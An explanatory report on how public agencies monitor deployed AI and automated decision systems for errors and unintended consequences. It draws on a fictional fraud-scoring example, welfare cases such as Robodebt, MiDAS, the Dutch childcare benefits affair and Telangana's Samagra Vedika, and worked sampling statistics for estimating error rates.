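# How people keep sight of errors and unintended consequences in deployed AI systems: monitoring in public-sector guidance

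## What does it mean for people to see the errors of a deployed AI system?

Monitoring a deployed AI system means repeatedly measuring it and collecting information about its effects, so that someone can notice and correct what goes wrong. A system is deployed once it is in at least partial working use, so a pilot with real claimants counts, but a prototype that still runs on old files does not. An agency is any public body that uses an AI system, whether it built or bought it. A supplier is the company or body that provides the system or the model inside it.

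Agencies need to monitor deployed AI systems because a wrong output usually looks exactly like a right one. For example, if an honest claim and a fraudulent claim both receive a risk score of 78, staff cannot tell them apart by score.

### A benefits office and its fraud model

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims a month, of which 300 are fraudulent. It buys a model that scores every claim from 0 to 100. Claims above 70 go to a caseworker, who investigates while the office holds the payment. The supplier tested the model on two years of old claims, the results looked good, and the office launches it in March. In an ordinary month, the model flags 600 claims, and the caseworkers find that 200 are fraudulent and 400 are honest.

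An error is an output that is wrong by the standard the system has to meet. The 400 flags on honest claims are errors, and so are the 100 fraudulent claims the model missed. The office knows about the 400 because a caseworker opened each file. Nobody opens the other 9,400 files, so the 100 misses go unnoticed. To find out how many there are, the office would need a random audit sample, in which people check cases drawn by chance, including ones the system did not flag, to estimate the error rate.

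Even for the files that somebody opens, the correct answer can be slow to arrive. Ground truth is the correct answer used to judge an output, here whether the claim really was fraudulent. The office has an investigator's finding after six weeks, which a tribunal may overturn a year later. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025), written for Australian federal agencies, warns in its glossary that the label people treat as ground truth may not match the real-world value.

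By autumn, Parliament has changed how a partner's earnings count, a warehouse has closed, leaving several hundred people with irregular wages claiming for the first time, and the supplier has replaced the component that reads payslips. The model now flags 750 claims a month, of which 550 are honest. Forty caseworkers share these claims, so each gets about four more a month than in spring, and none has any particular reason to think something is wrong. The changes include drift, which is a change over time in a system's inputs (the new claimants) or in the relation between inputs and correct answers (the new law). Drift can make the system less accurate.

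Meanwhile, people with odd payslips hear that they will wait six weeks for their money. Some of them, though eligible, stop applying, and claims fall to 9,500 a month. This is an unintended consequence, an effect of using the system that nobody planned, and it can occur even when each output is correct. A person who doesn't apply gets no score, so no accuracy figure can include her. The office might even read the lower caseload as good news. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, says in its guidance on diversity and inclusion that an algorithm that passes as fair or accurate can still have downstream consequences once people work with it. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests that agencies look for missing data, for instance by checking whether some demographic groups are not using the system at all.

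### Why testing before launch cannot settle the matter

Harder testing by the supplier might not have been enough. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, based on an eight-month analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes how the city tested hard on a system much like the fictional one. The city trained a model on past investigations to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. In a trial on real applications from 2021 and 2022, which had no consequences for the applicants, the model was 30 percent more likely to select someone wrongly if that person lacked Dutch citizenship. The city reweighted the training data, and most of the gap disappeared.

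The city then ran a live pilot from June to August 2023, and the pattern of errors reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, and it was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man. The number of investigations rose, but the chance of an investigation finding something barely changed. The city shelved the pilot that November.

Lighthouse Reports could explain part of this. More than half the cases in the training data were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas the city's staff had been flagging about 7 percent of the beneficiary population, so the threshold was probably too low for real life. It is less clear why the bias reversed. The pilot shows that a correction which worked on one set of applications can fail on the next, though three months of data from one city don't show that reweighting always backfires. Because the model fully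 replaced the staff's own screening during the pilot, the city no longer had a human process running beside it for comparison.

Some systems are also harder to check because they can give different outputs for the same input. A scoring model like the fictional office's will normally give the same claim the same score every time. If the office also used a language model to summarise claimants' letters, it could get a good summary of a letter on Monday and a misleading one on Tuesday. A test that ran each letter once would sample only one of the summaries the model might produce. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, defines monitoring broadly as any type of measurement after deployment and gives this variability as one reason why controlled tests fall short.

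Beyond that, no test before March could have covered a law that Parliament passed in the summer.

### The steps from an error to its correction

For people to see an error and respond to it, the error must leave a record, someone must look at the record and recognise the error, and someone must be able to act. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make slightly finer distinctions in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They ask whether overseers have the right information, can detect the relevant cues in it, interpret those cues correctly and are able to act, and whether a workable intervention exists at that moment. Their framework came out of a 2025 research seminar, and they have tried it on paper in four fields, including hiring and insulin delivery. That is a reason to trust it as a checklist, but it does not show that agencies using the framework catch more errors.

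An error is corrected only if all four steps work. If each step worked for 80 percent of errors, independently of the others, only about 41 percent of errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) would be corrected.

If a cleaner with three part-time employers makes an honest claim and gets a score of 78 in October, the office needs to keep her score, the data behind it and the version of the software that produced it. If it stores only the final decision, nobody can later work out whether the model, the payslip reader or a caseworker went wrong. One municipal system stores its calculations and results but automatically deletes them after three months, according to its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. That is long enough to cover the six weeks applicants have to object, but too short for anyone to compare this October's results with last October's unless somebody kept the totals.

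Next, opening the record has to be somebody's job. Gaube and colleagues insist that oversight needs to be explicitly assigned, and even then it can go wrong. In their worked example on hiring, two people formally held the role of overseer, which created a risk that neither would take responsibility. In the benefits office, the caseworkers look at claims and the supplier looks at its servers, so a monthly count of wrong flags could easily be assigned to neither.

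Errors can be hard to recognise, both in a single case and across many. The caseworker who opens the cleaner's file may see three legitimate employers and clear the claim within the hour. Or she may take the high score as a reason to keep digging, since people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. If she clears the claim, she has recognised only one wrong flag. To discover that the model now flags irregular wages in general, someone has to compare a few hundred cleared files and look for what they have in common.

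People who see an error also need the power to act on it. The caseworker can release the cleaner's payment, but she cannot change the threshold or switch the model off. Her manager may have that authority and still hesitate, because stopping the system would mean screening 9,500 claims by hand. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites a list of four things an effective overseer needs: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over her own conduct (which exhaustion or alcohol can impair), and the motivation to do the job properly. An overseer without the means to intervene mostly serves as someone to blame when the system fails. Gaube and colleagues call this an illusion of human control.

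### Who can see what

No single person in the story has the whole picture. In an office like the fictional one, the view divides roughly like this:

| Person | Can see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | The claimant's file, the score, the outcome of the investigation | Claims that the model let through; patterns across colleagues' cases |
| System owner (the official who runs the system) | Monthly totals, the share of flags that investigators confirm, software versions | The circumstances behind one odd claim; people who never applied; the inside of a supplier's model |
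| Senior official | Summary reports, costs, complaints that reach the top | Whatever the people below left out of the summary |
| Affected person | Her own circumstances, the delay, the decision letter | The score and the reasons for it; whether others had the same experience |
| Outside auditor | Records across many cases and years | What the agency never recorded or has deleted; what happens after the audit |

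The affected person, here the cleaner, knows the truth before anyone else does because she knows who employs her, but she may not know that there is a score to dispute. An MIT Technology Review article on the Amsterdam case observes that welfare scoring systems generally give people few ways to challenge or even understand what happens to them. Some of the secrecy is deliberate. The *MDL data science guide for operations*, from New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development, allows staff to release "some information" about a fraud model and more about a model that governs access to a service, presumably because fraudsters could also use the details.

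Outside auditors depend on the agency's cooperation. Data protection law kept Lighthouse Reports from seeing individual applicants' data, so the reporters designed tests, and the city, which was unusually willing to cooperate, ran them and shared aggregate results. When the city re-ran parts of its own earlier analysis, it couldn't fully reproduce the original results.

### Monitoring, human oversight, transparency and audit

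People often use these words as if they were interchangeable, and an agency can do well on one while neglecting another.

Human oversight means that named people can check, override or stop a system. When the caseworker clears the cleaner's claim, she is overseeing a single decision. If the office counts how many flags caseworkers clear each month and compares October with April, it is monitoring. An office whose caseworkers correct 550 wrong flags a month, with nobody adding them up, oversees decisions but does hardly any monitoring. There can also be monitoring without oversight, as when an analyst sees wrong flags rising on a chart but has no power to stop anything. The literature separates the terms less sharply. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as part of human oversight, and they distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from "systemic" oversight, in which someone follows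 the system over many cases in order to retrain or redesign it.

The Australian standard's glossary defines transparency as making appropriate information about a system available to the people with a stake in it. Publishing this information lets outsiders ask questions, but it does not measure how the system performs. Amsterdam described its model in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, under the name "Smart Check". According to the entry, the city analysed the algorithm for bias and will decide after the pilot whether the new way of working is better for residents. The city had made that decision by the end of November 2023. The entry explains how the model was supposed to work but does not mention the reversed bias. An explanation that once fitted a model can also become less meaningful as conditions drift, according to Data Responsibly's *Maintain your algorithms and transparency*.

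An audit examines a system at a particular time, and the auditor is often independent of the people who run it. An auditor who visited the benefits office in April would have found 400 wrong flags a month and could have given it an accurate and fairly reassuring report. By October the report would have been out of date. Still, an outside auditor can ask whether the office is measuring the right things, which monitoring cannot do, and a good audit draws on the records that monitoring has produced. Practitioners at NIST's workshops raised the question of how audits and monitoring should fit together, and it is still unsettled.

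### Where maintenance sits in a system's life

Maintenance is the work of keeping a deployed system fit for use, including monitoring, correcting, updating and withdrawing it. This is an old idea for ordinary government software. In *System Maintenance*, from Hong Kong's Digital Policy Office, maintenance begins when an agency accepts a system and puts it into production. The Maryland Department of Information Technology has an "operations and maintenance" phase that lasts until the system's termination date.

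Guidance on AI uses different labels for the same idea. The Digital Transformation Agency divides a system's life into discovery, operation and retirement. Its "monitor" stage follows deployment and includes operating and maintaining the system. Digital NSW's *Stage 4*, from the New South Wales state government, calls the stage "maintain" and makes continuous monitoring its primary objective. Someone who searches only for "monitoring" can therefore miss relevant instructions.

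Under the Australian standard, a team may need to go back to earlier work on the requirements, the data or the model when problems come up after deployment. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, says that when monitoring finds inadequate performance, the team can either retrain the model or, if the system is no longer fit for purpose, withdraw it.

Maintenance includes responding to incidents, which are events where a system caused or nearly caused harm and which call for a recorded response. If the new payslip reader had given every claim a score of 100 one Friday and stopped all payments over the weekend, the office would have had an incident, and everyone would have known by Monday. The rise from 400 wrong flags to 550 was too gradual to be obvious on any one day. To notice it, the office has to know what was normal before the model was introduced,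 which is why Digital NSW asks teams to set up their measurements before they introduce automation. If the office never counted how many honest claimants its caseworkers investigated before March, it cannot say in October whether the model has made things better or worse for honest claimants.

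## What has happened when errors in public systems went unseen?

Some of the best-documented failures of automated decisions in government come from welfare. Australia's Robodebt scheme, Michigan's unemployment-fraud system MiDAS, the Dutch childcare benefits administration and Samagra Vedika, a platform in the Indian state of Telangana, all produced wrong decisions for years. In each case, someone had evidence of the errors early on.

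Robodebt and MiDAS applied fixed rules written by people. The Dutch tax authority used a learned model to choose which parents to check, and Samagra Vedika uses machine learning to decide which records in different databases belong to the same person. The fixed-rule cases are still relevant to learned models, because a wrong debt notice looks equally official from either kind of system, and people have to check cases to find the errors in both. If anything, errors are easier to find in fixed rules, since a learned model often has no readable rule to inspect. Anyone who had the Robodebt formula could work out on paper whose debts it would get wrong, and it still ran for about four years.

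Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022) write in *De-Risking Automated Decisions* that when any automated system replaces front-line staff, the organisation loses people who could notice an odd case, use their discretion and explain their reasons to an auditor.

### Robodebt

Australian law bases welfare payments on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared people's fortnightly income reports with annual income figures from the tax office. If the two differed and the person did not explain the gap, the department spread the annual figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year.

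Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, loses her job, and truthfully reports no income while on benefits from January to June. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each. She therefore seems to have hidden income while on benefits, and the department demands money back for the months when she earned nothing.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and asked employers for details if the recipient could not explain an income discrepancy. The royal commission's overview, published in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), describes how the department moved the burden of proof to recipients and, from September 2016, sent out 20,000 notices a week. Only about 40 percent of people had made contact in the department's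 pilots, but nobody properly evaluated the pilots before the launch. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those in the online scheme.

The evidence arrived quickly, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) documents. In October 2016 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, received a high number about the scheme. On 8 November the department circulated its first internal report on tribunal appeals, which noted an emerging pattern but treated it as no cause for concern. The same month it set up a code for tracking complaints, with a box to tick for a "Potential Systemic Issue". Two weeks after the appeals report, its legal division recommended waiving a A$2,495 debt in full, because defending the debt would have cost more than it was worth and the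 tribunal might have used the case to examine averaging.

Nobody acted during the Australian summer of 2016–17 partly because senior staff were on holiday. When the story filled the newspapers, the head of the department was on leave, and a specialist in property and procurement was acting in the role. The chief counsel and the most senior social security lawyer were also away, and their replacements had no expertise in social security law. On 4 January 2017, the acting head assured the minister, on a colleague's advice, that the scheme was working as it should.

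That January, after the department's head told staff that nothing had changed in how it assessed income, a front-line worker wrote back that she had been "misled", The Canberra Times reported. Recipients could contest a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In 431 cases the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate, because the department had relied on averaging, and in 114 it accepted the method, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The department corrected the individual cases and did not appeal, but it kept averaging incomes for the next three years. The tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions, so claimants could not easily learn that others had won. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted that she had never read a key ruling from 2017, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling*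 (2023).

Some officials also hid what they knew. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a manager at the department, intentionally misled colleagues in the Department of Social Services as they prepared the proposal for Cabinet in 2015, and that Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the four other people it investigated of corrupt conduct. In an April 2017 report, the Ombudsman accepted that the debts raised by the scheme were accurate given the information available, and ministers then cited the report against their critics.

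Two recipients forced the government to act by going to the Federal Court in 2019. In September the Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt, and on 19 November the government announced that it would stop relying on averaged income alone. The announcement came three years after the internal report on appeals and about five years after government lawyers first doubted the method. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people. The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The catchwords of Justice Beach's (2026) judgment, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, include "fiasco in public administration".

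### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid parents towards childcare and checked their entitlement afterwards. From 2013 it used a machine-learning risk model to select applications for closer inspection. If an official then found a missing document or an unpaid contribution, the tax authority could demand the whole year's benefit back, which for some families meant tens of thousands of euros. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority had unlawfully used applicants' nationality to select applications.

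The model therefore influenced who came under suspicion, and a harsh reading of the law turned small mistakes into ruinous debts. Tens of thousands of parents suffered as a result.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the authority, wrote that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the public learned of her memo only in 2020. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of the same group in August 2017. Parents' lawyers, journalists and two members of parliament kept pressing the government until it admitted in 2019 that it had done wrong. A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

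### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the MiDAS software in October 2013. For almost two years, it could issue a finding of fraud without a human decision. One of its rules, which resembled Robodebt's, spread the wages an employer had reported for a quarter evenly over its weeks. A person who worked in April and claimed benefits in June could therefore appear to have concealed June wages. MiDAS then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped checking, and treated a failure to reply as grounds for a finding of fraud. The penalty could reach four times the disputed amount.

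Legal-aid lawyers saw the wrong findings early, one client at a time, but the agency had no count of its own. Claimants sued in 2015, and the agency stopped the fully automatic findings that year. It reviewed 22,427 of them and concluded that about 93 percent were wrong. It disclosed these results about three years after the launch. Common estimates put the number of people falsely accused at around 40,000.

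With errors that frequent, an official who spent perhaps a day or two reading the files for 20 randomly chosen findings could have expected to find 18 or 19 of them wrong.

### Samagra Vedika in Telangana

In Telangana, officials use software called Samagra Vedika to help decide who may hold a food security card, which entitles a poor family to subsidised grain. A family that owns a four-wheeled vehicle is ineligible. The software searches as many as 30 government databases for records that seem to concern the applicant. Because names and addresses vary between databases, it uses "entity resolution", in which machine-learning algorithms merge records that appear to describe the same person, according to Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024). The eligibility criteria themselves are fixed rules.

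*How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an Al Jazeera investigation reproduced by the Pulitzer Center, describes the case of Bismillah Bee, a widow who peels garlic for a living. She lost her ration card in 2016, and officials refused her a new one in 2021. The software had matched her husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, to a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. She traced the car's real owner with help from a charity, and officials accepted that the match was wrong. They then turned her down again, saying her family earned too much, which the reporters found was false.

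Officials could overrule the software if they gave reasons and evidence, but many apparently saw no point in doing so. In *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*, by The Reporters' Collective, one of the reporters says officials in several states told her they went by the algorithm's decision because "people lie and hide their wealth".

In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered Telangana to carry out field verification of all the ration cards it had cancelled under a 2016 central government directive. The News Minute's *Should be cautious* puts the number of cancelled cards at over 1.9 million, and Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards* puts it at 2.1 million. According to the Al Jazeera investigation, 491,899 people applied for re-verification. By July 2022 the state had processed 205,734 applications and approved 15,471.

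The figures do work out to 7.5 percent. An article in IDR, an Indian online magazine on development, gives the same figures, but it draws on the 2024 investigation, so it adds little independent confirmation.

The 15,471 approvals show that thousands of families had lost, or failed to get, food they were entitled to, but 7.5 percent is neither the software's error rate nor an upper limit on wrongful exclusions. Only about a quarter of the affected households had applied, if 1.9 million is the right total, and the state had dealt with 42 percent of the applications. The figure leaves out people who had moved, died or given up, and some refusals may have been as mistaken as Bee's. Samagra Vedika was also not behind every cancellation. The Caravan's *Cancelled ration cards deprived Telangana’s poor of food rations amid lockdown* connects the deletions to a search for duplicates after the state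 added Aadhaar numbers, India's biometric identity numbers, to its ration database. The state claims that it tags the wrong person with a vehicle or house in fewer than 5 percent of cases, but that figure measures something different, and the reporters' comparison of the two numbers is shaky.

Telangana had not made a general admission of fault by January 2024. South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reported that a senior official dismissed the concerns as "misgivings" and that the state was using the same technology to issue new ration cards.

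### Why a savings figure hides wrongful exclusions

Telangana's own figures from a 2016 pilot in Hyderabad were an early warning of errors. Officials removed about 100,000 ration cards. Around 19,000 people reapplied, and around 14,000 of them got their cards back after verification. According to IDR, the state reported a net removal of 86,000 cards and savings of 46 million rupees a month.

That comes to about 535 rupees per card. The total counts the same saving whether the card was taken from a family with a car or from a hungry family without one. It falls only when someone successfully complains, so it looks best where wrongly excluded people are least able to contest the decision. Nearly three quarters of those who reapplied in the pilot were eligible. Nobody can say how many of the other 81,000 were eligible, because finding out would have meant visiting a random sample of them.

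A savings target can also skew the errors toward wrongly flagging people. David Nolan, an algorithm researcher, told the Al Jazeera reporters that such a system has to find enough fraud to justify its cost. That makes it tempting to flag more people and accept more wrong flags.

When a government counts the people it restores, the known number of errors can change greatly. In the state of Haryana, which used a different family database, the chief minister admitted that 44,050 of 63,353 pensioners the state had struck off were eligible after all, according to The Reporters’ Collective.

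In June 2025 the newsroom ProPublica reported that a US government cost-cutting team had used a language model to pick out contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs might cancel. The model read only the opening part of each contract, and it valued more than a thousand of them at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The journalists discovered this by obtaining the code and the list of flagged contracts. An official who saw only a list of large, apparently wasteful contracts would have had little reason to doubt it.

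### Missing records and ignored records

| System | How it worked | People affected | From first signs to admission | What exposed the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Fixed rule | About 381,000 received refunds | Late 2016 to November 2019 | Federal Court cases |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Learned selection, then a strict legal rule | Tens of thousands of parents | 2017 to 2019 | Lawyers, journalists, members of parliament |
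| MiDAS | Fixed rules | Around 40,000 | About three years from launch | Lawsuits, then the agency's own review |
| Samagra Vedika | Learned matching, then fixed criteria | Total unknown; 15,471 approvals by July 2022 | 2016 onwards; no general admission by January 2024 | Supreme Court petition, then journalists |

MiDAS comes closest to a case with no usable record of the error, because the agency stored thousands of fraud findings without checking whether they were true. There was likewise little usable record of the errors affecting Hyderabad families who never reapplied, or Australians who paid a debt they did not owe because they no longer had payslips from five years earlier. Storing more data would not have revealed these errors, because someone had to go out and establish the facts.

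In Robodebt and the Dutch affair, by contrast, people inside government had written the problem down. The Australian tribunal had ruled on it hundreds of times, and Palmen had put it in a memo. The same was true of the Hyderabad pilot, where the state's own presentation listed the 14,000 restored cards beside the savings.

Good evidence can be hard to use when it arrives one case at a time. Of the 545 tribunal decisions on averaging, 79 percent went against the method, but they covered only people with the confidence and understanding to appeal. An official who wanted to play the figure down could fairly say that appellants were not typical. Settling a case also made it look as though the problem had been solved.

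Several of the 57 recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concern how evidence of errors reaches people who can act on it. The commission recommended proper channels for front-line staff to give feedback, a system for bringing significant tribunal rulings to senior officials, and publication of such rulings. It also proposed that the government consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

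### Would better monitoring have prevented the harm?

There is a good argument that monitoring would not have helped with Robodebt, because officials already knew about the legal problem. Government lawyers raised it in 2014, before there was a deployed system to monitor. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention income averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same. The government also never took receipt of a critical report by its consultants, and in 2018 the Department of Social Services left a law firm's advice against averaging in draft. Catherine Holmes, the royal commissioner, wrote in her preface that preventing a repetition would depend on "the will of the government of the day".

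Monitoring can falsely reassure an agency that has misread the law. If monitoring had checked only whether the software divided annual income correctly and followed the department's business rules, Robodebt might have scored well once the technical faults were fixed. The law required the use of actual fortnightly income, and only a check against that standard would have revealed the error.

But many people outside the inner circle did not know, including the Ombudsman and most of Parliament. If the department had randomly sampled 200 averaged debts in late 2016, obtained the payslips as its compliance officers used to, and recalculated each debt, it could have estimated how often averaging produced a debt that nobody owed. Officials would have found that number harder to explain away than complaints, and ministers who cared mainly about the budget would have learned that some of their savings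 were not real. This could plausibly have shortened the three years, provided that the Ombudsman also received the result.

The argument for monitoring is stronger in Michigan, where a small sample would have exposed a rule that was wrong nearly every time. It is less clear that monitoring would have helped in Telangana. Home visits would have found families without cars, but the state already knew of 14,000 restored cards in Hyderabad and expanded the system anyway.

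In the Netherlands, regularly comparing which parents the authority scrutinized could have revealed unequal treatment by nationality. But it would not have changed the demand for full repayment, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. Even a parent selected at random could have lost a year's benefit over a missing document.

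## How can an agency tell how often a running system is wrong, and whether that is changing?

To find out how often a deployed system is wrong, an agency has to compare its outputs with correct answers, including in cases that nobody had a reason to review. To find out whether the error rate is changing, it has to repeat the comparison in the same way months later. Getting the correct answers is usually the hard part, while the arithmetic is fairly simple.

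### What the agency has to log

For each case, the agency needs to log the inputs, the output, the model version, the threshold in force and the caseworker's decision. It should also log why a person looked at the case, whether because of a flag, a random draw or a complaint. Otherwise nobody can later pick out the randomly drawn cases, which are the only ones that represent the whole caseload.

Dates matter too, because a tribunal may reverse an investigator's finding long afterwards. If the fictional benefits office compares this spring's flags with last spring's, last spring looks worse even if the model made the same number of mistakes, because tribunals have had an extra year to reverse some of those findings. A fair comparison uses what the office knew about each batch after the same number of weeks. This requires the office to log the tribunal's ruling as a new entry instead of overwriting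 the investigator's finding.

Rao and colleagues report that practitioners at NIST's workshops complained of logs scattered across different parts of a system. In the benefits office, the payslip reader, the scoring model and the case-management software might each keep a log with its own numbering. A shared case number solves this and is much easier to add before launch than after.

### Why correct answers are late or missing

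Ground truth after deployment is often "delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", in the words of a paper that Rao and colleagues quote. The benefits office has all three problems. It waits six weeks for an investigator's finding and pays for the investigator's time phoning a claimant's three employers. If it refuses an eligible person's claim and she gives up, it may never learn of the mistake, and the refusal will look correct in the file. Michigan's MiDAS system treated failure to respond as grounds for a finding of fraud, so an official who scored it against the agency's own uncontested findings would have thought it nearly perfect.

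Correct answers are also scarcer for unflagged cases, because caseworkers mostly look at flagged ones. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on researchers who use AI to label their data, describes checking only the flagged records as common practice and warns that this overlooks missed cases. A model that correctly flagged one fraud a year and missed all the others would score 100 percent on such a check.

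### Counting false alarms and misses

A larger office might handle 100,000 claims a year. Its system flags 5,000 of them, and caseworkers find that 3,000 of those are invalid, meaning the person was not entitled to what she claimed. The other 2,000 flags are false alarms. A miss is an invalid claim the system did not flag, and the office does not yet know how many of the remaining 95,000 claims are misses.

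The office now picks 1,000 of those 95,000 claims at random, and caseworkers check them as thoroughly as flagged ones. They find that 20, or 2 percent, are invalid. If the same rate holds for all 95,000, the system missed about 1,900 invalid claims.

| | Flagged | Not flagged (estimated) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid claims | 3,000 | 1,900 | 4,900 |
| Valid claims | 2,000 | 93,100 | 95,100 |
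| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

The system therefore finds about 3,000 of 4,900 invalid claims, or 61 percent. Another draw of 1,000 might have turned up 14 invalid claims or 27, so the estimate needs a range around it. The usual choice is a 95 percent interval, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 samples. One standard formula, the Wilson interval, puts the rate between 1.3 and 3.1 percent, or roughly 1,230 to 2,920 misses. The system then finds between 51 and 71 percent of invalid claims. That range is wide, but before the audit the office could not have ruled out 10 percent.

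False alarms can look common or rare depending on the denominator. In this example, they make up 40 percent of flags but affect only 2.1 percent of valid claims. A supplier will probably quote the lower figure and a claimant's lawyer the higher one. Both are correct, so it is safest to report the counts as well.

A system may still be making errors even if an audit finds none. Suppose caseworkers check 300 randomly drawn cases and all of them are fine. If the true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of that result would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. So a clean sample of 300 cannot safely rule out a rate near 1 percent, which among 95,000 claims would still be about 950 misses. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate this limit. After *n* cases without an error, the rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*.

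A change in the error rate is harder to measure than the rate itself. If next year's sample of 1,000 contains 30 invalid claims instead of 20, the increase may be due to chance, because two samples of that size would differ by at least this much about 15 percent of the time even if nothing had changed. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise from 2 to 3 percent, the office would need to check about 3,800 unflagged claims each year. An office that can check only 1,000 will notice a doubling of misses but will often overlook a smaller rise.

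Random checks also burden people, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. The office can reduce this burden by sampling claims it has already paid, so that nobody waits for money. If caseworkers overlook some of the invalid claims in the sample, the true number of misses is higher than the estimate.

### Errors in small groups

Suppose people with several employers account for 1 percent of the unflagged claims, or 950. A random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of those claims. Even if all ten are valid, the rate of misses in the group could still be as high as 26 percent.

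The office can fix this with stratified sampling, dividing the claims into groups and drawing a set number from each. It might check 300 of the 950 claims from people with several employers and 700 of the other 94,050. Say it finds 15 invalid claims in the small group (5 percent) and 14 in the large one (2 percent). The interval for the small group now runs from about 3 to 8 percent, which is narrow enough to be useful.

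The office must then weight the groups by their real size. Five percent of 950 is about 48, and 2 percent of 94,050 is 1,881, so there are about 1,930 misses overall. An analyst who forgot the weights would see 29 invalid claims in 1,000, apply 2.9 percent to all 95,000 claims and report about 2,750 misses. Stratifying makes the figure for the large group somewhat less precise, widening its interval by about a fifth, because it rests on 700 cases instead of 1,000.

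False alarms need the same breakdown. NIST's *Measure*, part of a playbook that accompanies its framework for managing AI risks, recommends breaking results down by characteristics such as age, ethnicity, ability and region. An agency can do this only if it knows these things about the people it serves, and it often has no right or reason to ask. NIST is now updating the framework and will update the playbook afterwards.

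### The advances model at the UK's benefits department

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) already does some of this. People waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance. Since May 2022, a machine-learning model has scored these requests for fraud risk, according to the National Audit Office in *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. Staff review every request the model marks as high risk and decide whether to pay.

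The department also sends staff a random sample of low-risk requests to track what the model misses, as it explains in a fairness assessment of the *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). The referral shows neither the risk rating nor that the model was involved, according to the department's entry for the *Universal Credit Advances Model* in the UK's public register of algorithms. This is a good design, because caseworkers who can't tell flagged requests from randomly selected ones have no reason to treat the flagged ones more harshly.

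The department reports that fraud is 2.9 times as common among flagged requests as in the control sample. The sample combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions", but the department has presumably weighted it, because an unweighted half-and-half mix could not give a ratio above 2. If the control sample represents all requests, the share of fraud that the model finds is 2.9 times the share of requests that it flags. A model that flags 5 percent of requests would find about 15 percent of the fraud, and one that flags 20 percent would find 58 percent. The department withholds from the register entry how many requests the model handles or flags, so outsiders cannot calculate the share of fraud it finds.

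Even the department is unsure how much fraud there is. Its permanent secretary, Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, told Parliament that it had no formal random enquiry programme for advances and so could not give precise statistics. It estimated fraud in 2024–25 at between nothing and £60 million, out of £0.8 billion paid. He did not explain why the control sample could not supply a better figure. The sample may be too small, or a quick review before payment may not establish the facts as firmly as a full enquiry would. Over three years, staff rejected around 7,000 requests that the model had picked out, which directly saved less than £5 million. The department has since sent the committee an assessment of the model's effectiveness (2026).

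The results by group show why an agency has to check more than the average error rate. Applicants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44, and flags on them were 0.58 times as likely to be right. People who were not UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely to be flagged as UK nationals, and flags on the two groups were right about equally often. Since most requests are honest, honest applicants who were not UK nationals must have been a little over twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as honest UK nationals. DWP judged that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination", but it decided to retrain the model to reduce the differences by age and nationality.

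Applicants aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely to be flagged. This is the largest figure in the assessment, but it deserves the least weight because these applicants made up 0.1 percent of the data and were an unusual group, since most people of that age cannot claim Universal Credit. The department could not report results for race, disability or the other characteristics protected by British equality law, because too few of the claimants flagged as high risk had answered its optional equality questions. It requires a response rate of at least 70 percent. Both of the department's measures concern flagged requests, so neither shows whether the model misses more fraud in one group than another.

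The department also counts a flag as correct when a caseworker refuses the payment, even if the applicant was honest and the refusal was wrong.

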